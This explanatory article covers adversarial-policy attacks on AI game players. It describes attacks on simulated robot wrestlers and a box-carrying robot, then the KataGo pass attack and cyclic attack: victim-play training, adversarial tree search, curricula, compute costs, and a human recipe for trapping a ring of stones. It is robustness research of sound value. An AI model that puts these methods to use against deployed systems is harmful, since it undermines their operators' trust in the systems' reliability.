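Each of the 20 components is a bell-shaped cloud with centre μₖ, shape Cₖ and weight wₖ. A list of activations far from all the clouds gets a low likelihood p(h). The researchers tried between 5 and 80 components and chose 20, which in most cases gave the highest likelihood to games held out from the fitting.

The adversary produced the least likely activations of any opponent, so the victim's network was in an unusual state when it lost to the adversary. However, low likelihood often occurs without the kind of failure that the adversary causes. The randomly moving opponent rarely won outside Kick and Defend, yet its activations were only slightly more likely than the adversary's. (Adam Gleave told Filan that they were "much more likely", which is stronger than the published description.) Normal opponents that had not been used for the fitting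 produced activations almost as likely as those from the held-back games, except in humanoid sumo, where their activations were as unlikely as those from random play.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A victim observes its own joints as well as its opponent's, so once it starts to stumble, its activations will become unusual whatever made it stumble. The averages combine the moments before a fall with those after it. The model also measures how far the activations differ from those in games against one fully trained opponent, rather than from those across the victim's whole training. The runner's training, for example, included early opponents that had not yet learned to stand.

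The researchers plotted the same kind of data with t-SNE, a method that places lists of numbers on a flat map so that similar lists are close together. In one kicker's map, made from 5,000 timesteps per opponent, the points for the adversary, the random goalie and a normal goalie fell into separate regions, and the adversary's points were the most spread out. But t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances or cluster sizes, and the researchers chose the map's main setting from eight candidates because it gave the clearest picture. The map illustrates the separation but adds little evidence about its cause.

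Adam Gleave's best guess, he told Filan, was that self-play teaches a victim to rely on any cue that helps against its usual opponent. A kicker might learn to adjust its step to the way the goalie is facing. If the adversary then takes that cue to an extreme by contorting its body, the kicker could adjust so much that it loses its balance. This would explain why blinding the victim protects it and why most random postures do not harm it. The activation data do not test this explanation, because they do not identify which cues the victim responded to.

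### Does it matter how much of the observation the adversary controls?

Another possible explanation is that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary can control more numbers in its observation. Gleave and colleagues based this proposal on several studies that had concluded that image classifiers are easier to fool when their inputs contain more numbers. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 numbers in humanoid sumo and 15 in ant sumo, and the attacks did far better against the humanoids.

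That is a single comparison, and the two bodies differ in much more than these numbers. Humanoids also lose their balance far more easily than ants, so the same bad decision is more likely to make a humanoid fall. *RoboStriker* (2026), on humanoid boxing, also describes how small shifts in an opponent's behaviour can upset a humanoid's balance and make self-play training collapse. Adam Gleave acknowledged the problem to Filan, who suggested pitting an ant adversary against a humanoid victim. If the ant did as well as a humanoid adversary, the victim's poor balance would be the likelier explanation. The researchers had not tried this because OpenAI had released no victims trained for such a match.

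Gleave also told Filan that the attack would probably be hard in a very simple world where the adversary controlled only two coordinates. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) succeeded in almost exactly that situation. Their robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The robot's input is twelve numbers, only two of which give the human's position, and the robot doesn't need to keep its balance. While the robot was being trained, the human wandered at random.

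Lim and Soh then trained the human to lower the robot's score. The adversarial human often loitered in a small area near the edge of the map, and the robot stopped moving, in one case for the rest of the game. A robot's average score fell by as much as 126%, which is possible because each timestep carries a small penalty, so scores can go below zero. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control many inputs, although controlling more may still make attacks easier. The result also counts against the claim in *SUB-PLAY* (2024) that self-play is the fundamental reason adversarial policies exist, since these robots had never trained by self-play.

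Unfamiliarity seems to explain much more here than it did for the runner. Some adversaries did as much harm to robots they had not trained against as to the one they had, which suggests a gap that all the robots shared. The wandering human had also covered only part of the map. When Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human that walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time, covering much more of the map, the robots averaged at least 5.27 out of a possible 6 points against every adversary. The robots' networks still gave weight to the human's position, so the robots had not become robust by ignoring it. Lim and Soh don't say whether they trained new adversaries against these robots, which would be a harder test. They also warn that covering the possible observations this thoroughly may be infeasible in more complex tasks.

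## How do you train an attacker against a Go program that looks ahead?

The robot experiments left open whether adversarial policies can also beat strong players. The simulated runners and wrestlers moved far less well than people do, and they used no search. Opponents could also often beat them by causing small errors of movement. A slight disturbance may not affect a Go player in the same way, because the player chooses among separate moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea on KataGo, a professional-level Go program that uses search, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of their 2023 paper.

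### A harder victim

KataGo had beaten two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The 2022 network, KataGo's strongest when the attack began, had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one day's work by an Nvidia V100 graphics processor). It seemed plausible that a program this strong was already close to a Nash equilibrium.

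KataGo's user can also adjust its strength by changing how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network without search plays like a weak professional, or roughly a top-100 European player. With 8 playouts per move it would be among the top 500 players in the world, and beyond 128 it is superhuman. These figures come partly from a chain of comparisons between programs, which assumes that strength is transitive. That assumption is awkward in a study of non-transitive results, but few would dispute the rough order.

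The researchers measured the adversary's training cost as well as its win rate, to rule out an "attack" that simply trains KataGo for longer.

### Learning from games against a frozen opponent

As with the robots, the victim stays fixed while the adversary learns. Wang and colleagues train the adversary with a modified version of KataGo's own learning algorithm. KataGo's self-play training uses the moves of both sides. In their version, called victim-play, the adversary plays against the frozen victim and learns only from its own turns, because learning from the victim's turns would teach it to imitate the victim. A DeepMind team had already built a method called approximate best response on the same idea, and Wang and colleagues do not present theirs as a conceptual breakthrough.

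The adversary's network is small, and each evaluation takes about a forty-eighth of the arithmetic that the 2022 network needs. The adversary starts with random weights, partly because gray-box access does not let the attacker copy the victim's. Random weights also encourage the adversary to find weaknesses, whereas a copy of KataGo might only get slightly better at Go.

The drawback, as with the robots, is a lack of early wins to learn from, since a randomly initialized network wins practically no games against a professional-level opponent. KataGo's training method already contains a partial remedy. Its network has extra heads that play no part in choosing moves, including one that predicts the opponent's next move and another that predicts which player will own each point of the board. KataGo's developer, David Wu, added such heads to speed up learning. They help the adversary because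 it can learn from who ended up with each of the 361 points even when it loses, so it can learn something about Go before its first win.

The other remedy is a curriculum, a series of gradually harder opponents. Self-play provides one automatically, but a frozen victim's strength doesn't change during training. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, describe two ways to make KataGo easier to beat at first: using an older version of its network and giving it less search. The KataGo project publishes saved versions, or checkpoints, from its whole training history. The first attack trained against checkpoint 127, a smaller network, and then checkpoints 200, 300, 400, 469 and 505, all without search. Checkpoint 505 is the 2022 network. The adversary moved to the next checkpoint whenever it was winning more than half of its games.

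### A search tree with two networks

Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS) uses the adversary's network on the adversary's turns and the victim's network on the victim's turns. KataGo's standard search would instead model the victim as playing like the adversary. The attacker needs gray-box access because A-MCTS has to run the victim's network on positions that may never arise in the game.

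In the basic variant, A-MCTS-S, the search handles the adversary's turns as usual. At the victim's turns, it samples a move from the victim's policy head. When averaging values, the search leaves out the adversary network's evaluations of positions where the victim is to move, presumably because that network has learned only from the adversary's turns.

A small tree with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that the adversary holds a corner and has a few weak stones in the victim's area. It would win if both players passed now, but the victim could still capture the weak stones. The adversary considers a quiet move in its corner, and six playouts go that way:

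1. The first playout adds the position after the quiet move. It is the victim's turn, so this position has no weight in the average.
2. The second draws a reply from the victim's policy head, which gives passing 80% and capturing 20%. It draws a pass, and the adversary's value head rates the resulting position at 0.9, meaning a 90% chance of winning.
3. The third draws a pass again and continues down the tree. The adversary's best move there is also to pass, which ends the game in a win, so this playout scores 1.
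4. The fourth draws the capture, and the value head rates the new position at 0.1.
5. The fifth goes the same way as the third and scores 1.
6. So does the sixth.

The average is (0.9 + 1 + 0.1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. If the adversary's other moves are worth about 0.3, it plays the quiet move and waits for the victim to pass. An ordinary search would look for the reply that is worst for the adversary, the capture. It would value the quiet move at about 0.1 and reject it, even though this victim passes four times out of five.

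The estimate of 0.8 is right only for a victim that plays directly from its policy head. A victim that searches might find that passing loses and capture the stones instead, in which case the quiet move would be worth about 0.1. A-MCTS-S therefore underestimates any victim that searches. The other two variants model the victim more accurately but require more computation. The last column of the table gives the number of network evaluations per move when the adversary makes 200 visits, about half of them at the victim's turns, and the victim makes 64.

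| Variant | How it predicts the victim's move | Accuracy | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A-MCTS-S** | Runs the victim's network once | Nearly exact if the victim does not search | 200 |
| **A-MCTS-S++** | Averages the victim's network over up to eight rotated and mirrored boards, as KataGo does | Exact if the victim does not search | Up to 900 |
| **A-MCTS-R** | Runs a complete new search for the victim | Exact, apart from chance, if it copies the victim's settings | 6,500 |

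A-MCTS-R needs 100 × 64 evaluations for the victim's turns plus 100 for the adversary's, or 6,500 per move. With 600 adversary visits and a victim that makes 4,096, the total rises to about 1.2 million. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the first adversary with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R mainly to measure how much a better model of the victim would help.

Simulating the victim with fewer visits than it really uses can also help. In 50 games against a victim with a million visits, a later adversary lost nine, and a Go expert found that in five of those it had lost a winning position through a mistake. The researchers returned to the last winning position in each of the five games and let the adversary search again with A-MCTS-R. Simulating the victim with only 100 visits was enough to find the right move in three of the games, and 100,000 visits were enough in all five. Five hand-picked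 positions cannot establish a win rate, but they show that the adversary was losing games because it modeled the victim poorly.

### The pass attack

The first adversary trained this way won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train the victim. It had played about 92,000 games, compared with 57 million in the victim's training.

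The adversary claims one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and scatters a few weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the rules in *The game of Go*, an empty point counts for a player only if no path of empty points connects it to an enemy stone, so one enemy stone can keep a whole connected area of empty points from counting.

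Suppose the adversary plays Black and the game stops after 95 moves without any captures. Of Black's 48 stones, 38 wall off a corner containing 90 empty points and 10 lie in White's area. White has 47 stones, and the remaining 176 empty points form one connected area that touches stones of both colours.

| | Black (adversary) | White (KataGo) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stones** | 48 | 47 |
| **Empty points that reach only this colour** | 90 | 0 |
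| **Komi** | 0 | 6.5 |
| **Total** | 138 | 53.5 |

Black wins by 84.5 points. If White had captured the 10 stray stones before passing, and its own stones sealed off the rest of the board, White would have had 233 points plus komi against Black's 128 and won by 111.5. Playing the stones needed for the capture would not have reduced White's score, because under area scoring a stone is worth as much as the empty point it fills.

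The real games had similar margins. Wang and colleagues examined 250 of them and found that KataGo passed and lost in 247. It won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points. It was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score to within about two points, so a neural network can evaluate these positions correctly. The researchers conjecture that KataGo misjudged them because they differ so much from the positions in its self-play games.

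A crude strategy can sometimes exploit the same weakness. The researchers wrote a program that plays random legal moves around the edge of the board, and it won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network playing without search. Checkpoint 127, also playing without search, lost every game to this program and to another that chose moves completely at random. But these simple programs usually won only because of the komi and almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

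The adversary is a poor Go player. In the games on FAR AI's *Human games* page, Tony Wang, a novice and one of the attack's inventors, beats it twice by more than 250 points. Yet the adversary beats a professional-level network that would easily beat Wang. The attack is also specialised. As training went on, the adversary's win rate against checkpoint 127, a weaker player than the 2022 network, fell from over 90% to about 22%.

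### Is this just a scoring technicality?

Many Go players thought that KataGo had really won these games, because two human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead. *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains several versions of this objection. Some participants argued that KataGo's developers had built it for human users and that it was sensibly following human conventions, so the researchers had beaten it at a different game.

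The evidence is against this explanation. KataGo has optional settings that make it pass more readily for human opponents, and Wang and colleagues had turned them off. They scored the games under a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules that was the most common ruleset in KataGo's training. David Wu estimated that this version made up a few percent of the training, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting variants that differ only in details irrelevant to the attack. The network also receives the current rules as input. The automatic removal of dead stones could not help KataGo, because its territory in these games did not meet the strict condition for removal. One Go player in the LessWrong discussion argued that the researchers had changed the rules, but withdrew the claim after checking that condition.

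According to Mind Matters (2022), Tony Wang replied that KataGo can detect that passing loses but does not look far enough ahead when it has little search. That answers the complaint about the rules, but a participant in the LessWrong discussion raised a better objection. They argued that the policy head suggests moves for the search to check, so it need not be right about every odd position. Training it to detect these traps might take up capacity that would be more useful elsewhere, or make KataGo annoyingly reluctant to pass. According to the same discussion, Wu found that the network alone did make losing passes in the published positions, but that even a tiny amount of search stopped them.

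The first version of the paper reported much more success against search, including a 54% win rate against the 2022 network with 64 visits, a strength the researchers then considered comparable to the best human players. They later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches. Against a victim with 8 visits, the adversary won only 15.3% of games with A-MCTS-S and 87.8% with A-MCTS-R. At 16 visits, A-MCTS-R won only 8%. FAR AI's *Pass attack* page gives the limit of the attack as around 8 visits. The pass attack therefore shows a serious flaw in a network that plays at a professional level without search, but it hardly threatens KataGo as people normally use it.

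Gleave and colleagues reply that the flaw is interesting whatever the rules, because KataGo has no built-in idea of how people play Go. They think it is largely luck that the weakness doesn't matter under human rules, and that this may also be why nobody had noticed it in years of use. Some game theorists objected instead that textbooks had long explained that simple self-play can leave a player exploitable. The researchers answered that most of the machine-learning experts they had consulted expected the attack to fail.

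### The rule against early passing

The researchers then made the pass attack impossible by restricting the moves KataGo can choose after its search. The patched program may pass only if it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory, which is territory a player keeps even if they pass every turn. It also may not play inside that territory, because it could fill in its own eyes and lose the groups around them.

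The adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the 2022 network with this rule, which confirms that the victim had been losing because it passed early. But the rule makes KataGo play on when the result is obvious, and the average game against the adversary grew from 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a typical professional game. The rule also relies on an algorithm for a specific concept in Go. Developers who knew less about their system's task might not be able to write an equivalent.

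The patch also introduced a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whoever plays first in a shared area loses stones there, so both players do best to leave it alone. The patched program often can't, because the rule forbids it to pass while it has other legal moves. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the unpatched 2022 network passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. The researchers discovered this weakness when they trained an adversary starting from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights. The adversary learned to set up such standoffs repeatedly, but it lost to the unpatched network.

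FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* page explains that the patch was meant to push the adversary towards a more interesting attack. The main training run against patched victims again started from random weights, but with a much longer curriculum of 28 stages. The first victim was checkpoint 39, an early, weak network without search, and later stages worked up to the 2022 network. The victim's visits then increased in steps from 1 to 131,072 per move. Once the victim was searching, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance. The resulting adversary wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones, which makes KataGo lose under any scoring convention, and it can do so even when KataGo searches enough to be superhuman.

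## How does the cyclic attack beat superhuman KataGo?

The adversary gives KataGo most of the board and lets it surround a few of the adversary's stones. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, called a cyclic group. The adversary then encloses the ring from outside and fills its liberties until a single move captures the whole ring. The ring is usually so large that its capture decides the game.

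### One game, from the opening to the capture

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the patch against early passing.

The adversary opened badly. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine thinks a strong human would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary started a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. These stones were dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played close to the edges, which left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helps the adversary later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in areas where it is already strong.

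Over more than a hundred moves, starting at move 74, the adversary used its dead stones to lead KataGo to form a group that looped round and connected to itself, and built a wall around that group. The adversary now had stones both inside and outside KataGo's ring. Each stone it placed against the ring took away one of the ring's liberties.

A ring in this position can usually survive by capturing part of the wall, connecting to friendly stones beyond it, or making two eyes. Until move 189, KataGo had simple ways to save its ring, and saving it would have won the game by a huge margin. According to Pelrine, even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a way to do so. KataGo played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer escape. After another 109 moves, the adversary won by 83.5 points.

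KataGo typically gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when its estimate collapses. The adversary's estimates are less extreme and change more slowly.

Sometimes KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swings back and forth before the capture. *Game analysis*, a page on the attack's website, follows a game in which KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. Its estimate was 91% at move 248, under 1% at 250, over 99% at 254, under 1% at 266, 99% at 268 and under 1% at 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. The players were fighting a ko, which may explain the swings. Each exchange of threats delays the capture by a few moves, perhaps beyond the point KataGo's search had reached.

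When the attack fails, the adversary loses heavily, because it has given away nearly everything else. Pelrine examined ten such defeats. In every one, KataGo had built a ring or was one stone short of it. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let it escape. One cause was that the adversary modelled KataGo as a player without search, and so did not predict that it would defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the wall, but mostly with moves a player might make anyway to finish off a won game, so these moves don't show that KataGo had recognised the threat.

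### How the adversary learned the attack

Adam Gleave recalled that, after the patch, the team doubted whether their method could beat the stronger victim and considered cancelling the training run. They let it continue because they had some idle processors, and a few days later the win rate jumped.

Pelrine's review of games from the whole training run shows that the adversary won in other ways before it used the ring. At first, it beat only a weak early checkpoint, with no strategy that he could identify. After about 220 million training steps, it was consistently beating the 2022 network playing without search. It did this by attacking large groups with few liberties, most of which were not rings. It left many of its own stones around the target open to immediate capture. KataGo would often fill one of its last two liberties to connect two groups, then lose both on the next move. This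 attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

Rings became the usual method after about 270 million training steps, but the adversary still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. Pelrine attributes this to the capture coming too soon after KataGo's mistake, so that a moderate search could detect it. The attacks that succeeded against search left at least three moves between the mistake and the capture. The final adversary, trained for 545 million steps, had learned to leave this longer gap.

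### How much does search protect KataGo?

Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network, with 512 playouts per move, is rated more than 600 points above the best human player. Under the Elo formula, a 600-point gap means winning about 97% of games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same team, puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. All the games in the table except those without search used far more search than either figure. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

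| KataGo's visits per move | Patched against early passing? | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
| 4,096 | No | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | No | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | No | 36 of 50 | 72% | 57–84% |

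The adversary trained only against patched victims but also beat the unpatched program, so the patch cannot be the cause of KataGo's defeats.

The interval in the last row contains every true win rate p that would make a result of 36 wins in 50 games reasonably likely. Its two ends satisfy

P(at least 36 wins | p = 0.575) = 0.025

P(at most 36 wins | p = 0.838) = 0.025

Even at the low end, the adversary wins more often than it loses. The results for one million and ten million visits are too close to show whether the last tenfold increase in search helped KataGo. The drop in the adversary's win rate from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 72% is too large to be chance, but it took about 2,400 times as much search.

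Ten million visits per move are also impractical for most purposes, because they take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits per move when it beat top professionals. To finish the games in reasonable time, the researchers split the largest search across 1,024 parallel threads, which makes a program somewhat weaker than running the same number of visits in a single thread.

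More search could lower the adversary's win rate without making KataGo better at judging rings. The more KataGo searches, the less it resembles the adversary's model of it, so the adversary makes more mistakes. KataGo might also build fewer rings. To test its judgement separately, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. More search improved KataGo's judgement of these positions. It preferred a winning move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

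Those games came from an older adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The final adversary's traps are deeper. In 25 of its wins against ten million visits, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins by the older version. The researchers also took five positions from games that the final adversary had won against one million visits, and let KataGo search each with a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. Because these positions all came from defeats, the test doesn't measure how often KataGo would fail with a billion visits, but it shows that searching a thousand times more doesn't always correct the mistake.

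Extra search helps so slowly because the network's biases also affect the search. If the policy and value heads both treat the ring as safe, most of the additional visits go to lines that seem to confirm this, until one of them reaches the capture. Simpler forms of tree search have related problems. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites a 2007 proof by Coquelin and Munos that a standard version can, in the worst case, need time that grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. It also cites later evidence that this version misjudges "shallow traps", positions in games like chess where the opponent has a short forced win. KataGo uses a different formula to choose its lines, so neither result applies to it directly.

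Search can also keep developers from noticing a faulty value head. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested AlphaZero on a game small enough to check every legal position. AlphaZero played perfectly, yet its value head was wrong about many positions and sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a won position. Search can make up for such errors in a game that small, but in Go an opponent can look for errors that search cannot correct.

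Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary's strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and larger searches may have hurt it. This is probably because of how it models KataGo. A-MCTS-S underestimates a victim that searches, so a larger search only makes the adversary's planning more precise against an opponent weaker than the real one. Consistent with this, the older adversary won all its test games with the more accurate A-MCTS-R and did worse with a model that takes less compute.

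### Was the attack cheap?

Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train the 2022 network. Most of the benefit came earlier in training. An adversary trained with 4.7% of the victim's compute won 65% of games against the patched network at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 7.6% won 94%.

The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's training. Relative to KataGo's training, the attack used more compute than this suggests, because the attacker has to run the victim's search in every training game, and the victims in the last stages of the curriculum used a lot of search.

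The 14% figure is low partly because people had been training KataGo for so long. The original version became superhuman after only 513 GPU-days of training, less than a quarter of what the cyclic attack used. The cyclic attack also used about 109 times as much compute as the pass attack. A well-funded group could easily afford that, but few hobbyists could. But an attacker only has to train the adversary once to use it against every copy of the same network, and people can learn the strategy from its games without using any compute.

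The adversary's games against people show that it is not a strong Go player in general, although a budget of that size could have produced one.

### An amateur beats the program that beats KataGo

Tony Wang, the novice who beat the pass adversary, also beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The researchers then let the public play it on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level.

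The adversary was at a disadvantage in all these games because it modelled its human opponents as KataGo without search. Nobody has tested whether the adversary would have beaten Wang with an accurate model, but FAR AI predicts that it would still have lost, since it already does poorly against KataGo checkpoints that it did not train to beat.

The results form the kind of loop Wang and colleagues were looking for, in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, a novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

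Such a loop is surprising in light of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), which pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for the number of loops at that skill level. In the middle, players of similar strength have different styles, and one style may counter another. At higher skill levels, the result depends increasingly on skill alone, so there are fewer loops.

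In the strictest version of the idea, strategies fall into layers, and every member of a higher layer beats every member of a lower one. No loop can cross layers, because a lower-layer player would have to beat a higher-layer one. The Go results would therefore put KataGo, the professionals, the novice and the adversary in the same layer.

Czarnecki and colleagues recognise that real games are not so tidy and also use a looser grouping, called Nash clustering. It finds an equilibrium for all the players in a sample, puts every player that the equilibrium uses into the top cluster, removes them, and repeats with the rest. Suppose the sample consists of KataGo, a professional, a novice and the adversary, which beats KataGo in 97.3% of games. Assume that KataGo always beats the two humans, the professional always beats the novice, and both humans always beat the adversary. The equilibrium is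 then a mix of 34% KataGo, 34% adversary and 32% professional, without the novice. The adversary is therefore in the top cluster and the novice in the one below, although the novice always beats the adversary.

Czarnecki and colleagues' evidence could not have revealed a loop like this. They tested Go only on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards, using simple search programs of varying strength, while the cyclic adversary builds its rings and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12. Later studies looked at human games. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), Sanjaya, Wang and Yang used more than a billion records from two chess servers and found the most loops among players rated around 1300 to 1700, with fewer among weaker and stronger players. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in over 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Both studies sampled people trying to play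 well, and neither trained an opponent to beat one particular player.

Czarnecki and colleagues do allow for strange loops, and prove that Go contains one of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each player first uses its stones on one half of the board to spell out an identification number. Each then reads the other's number and wins or resigns according to a fixed table. They expected such strategies to be weak and people to have no reason to play them. They also warned that reinforcement learning can find very weak strategies that still beat the opponents it trains against, a description that fits the cyclic adversary fairly well. Their account did not lead people to expect that one of those opponents would be a program far stronger than any human.

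The loop could fit the thesis if KataGo is still far from the top. Under the thesis, loops shrink as players approach a Nash equilibrium. A player can be much better than people without being close to that equilibrium, and the win rates support this reading. With 4,096 visits, KataGo scores 0.027 against the adversary, while a perfect player would score 0.5 against another perfect player. KataGo's exploitability is therefore about 0.47 or more, where 0.5 is the worst possible. With ten million visits, the low end of the interval for the adversary's win rate still implies an exploitability of at least 0.07.

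## Can people carry out the attack, and is a program that loses to it still superhuman?

Finding the cyclic attack took more than two thousand GPU-days, but a strong amateur can learn it by studying the adversary's games. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, did this and then played the attack without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games on the KGS server, under the usual conditions for human players, against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with each using 100,000 visits per move.

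Pelrine even won after giving the KGS bot a head start of nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine is a strong player but not a professional. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, puts him at about 6-dan amateur level, which it compares to an international master in chess. The post also gives a short recipe for the attack, meant for readers with sound basic skills. It advises them, against normal Go judgement, to start filling the ring's liberties even if their count shows they will lose the race, because the program will play elsewhere.

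Other people have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. In comments under the forum post, Wang and colleagues say that someone on the video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo with a nine-stone handicap. None of these players needed to run the victim's network during a game. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one.

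### Why the trained adversary does worse against other programs

The adversary itself transfers much less well. Wang and colleagues tested it without further training against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, compared with 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Its search still modelled both opponents as KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies.

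One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* took these low figures to mean that the flaw belonged to KataGo alone. The researchers replied that the adversary's few wins all came from the cyclic attack, and that even 3.5% is far too many for such a weak player. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores 3.5% is rated

400 · log₁₀(0.965 / 0.035) ≈ 576 points

below the opponent. The top-ranked human had a rating of 3,828 at the time, so someone who scored 3.5% against that player would be rated around 3,250, among the best 250 players in the world. The adversary loses to a novice. The commenter withdrew the objection.

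David Wu, KataGo's developer, reported in the same discussion that he had tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent AlphaZero-type program. All three badly misjudged the rings, as KataGo does. He concluded that the programs share the weakness and that the adversary fails against the others mainly because it trained against only one program.

In Wu's fuller explanation, the victim could ruin the plan by accident during the long stretch of the game before the trap closes, just by playing a natural move that happens to disrupt it. An attacker can guard against this by leaving as few such moves as possible, which works against any opponent with the blind spot, or by leaving many but only where its particular victim never plays. Training against one frozen network favours the second way, because the adversary can memorise that network's habits. Another program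 may be no better than KataGo at detecting the danger, but it has slightly different preferences among moves it rates as equally good, so it may refute the attack by chance.

Small differences of this kind compound over a game. Suppose the victim has 100 moves in which it could spoil the adversary's plan. If each move has a 0.03% chance of spoiling it, the plan survives 97% of the time (0.9997¹⁰⁰). If the chance is 3%, the plan survives 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). These per-move chances are invented, but they show how the adversary could do very well against KataGo and very badly against another program with the same blind spot.

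Wu has also noticed that after reaching a winning position, the adversary often makes mistakes that put it back in a losing one, sometimes several times, before it captures the ring. KataGo rarely punishes these mistakes, so the adversary has never learned to avoid them. Most people who use the attack are less reliable than the adversary at setting up the ring, because they have practised less against any one program, but once they are winning they remove the opponent's chances to escape. Wu thinks their way of playing transfers better to other programs.

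This is consistent with the human wins against several programs, but it is based on Wu's observation of games, not on an experiment. Training a new adversary against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would test it directly. Wu expects the adversary would win consistently.

### Ke Jie's advice to play badly

In August 2026 the attack reached a wider audience in China through Ke Jie, a Go professional with eight world titles who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017. The Chinese portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), reported that he said on a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by pretending to be stupid. The player makes confusing moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly dies. Ke called this a bug, not a win through real strength, and said it worked even when the player gave the program a nine-stone handicap.

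Ke said the method came from researchers who had set a very weak AI against a top one, and that people then found they could use it too. That history and the nine stones closely match the cyclic attack, though the account does not mention rings. It also does not identify the program or version, or list any games. A user of Phoenix's self-publishing service posted the account, so it is better evidence of what Ke said than of how often the method works on current programs.

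Ke added that he would certainly have won in 2017 if he had known about the bug. Nobody outside DeepMind can check this, because the company never released AlphaGo.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, had beaten KataGo 2–1 in an official match in Seoul. Shin received a two-stone handicap in every game, which PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits. He had accepted a proposal to play with a handicap and chosen two stones. The Korean reporter 이하영 (2026), in *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”*, quotes him as saying before the match that nobody can beat today's AI in an even game. He expected to be the favourite with three stones and thought two would be worth trying.

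A two-stone handicap in effect gives Black an extra move at the start. Lantz, in *go lives*, writes that KataGo also received only half a point of komi, whereas about 7.5 would be fair in an even game. Estimates of Shin's starting lead range from about 17 to 18.5 points.

KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News). It had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin had five hours per game, then one 30-second overtime period. He could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group.

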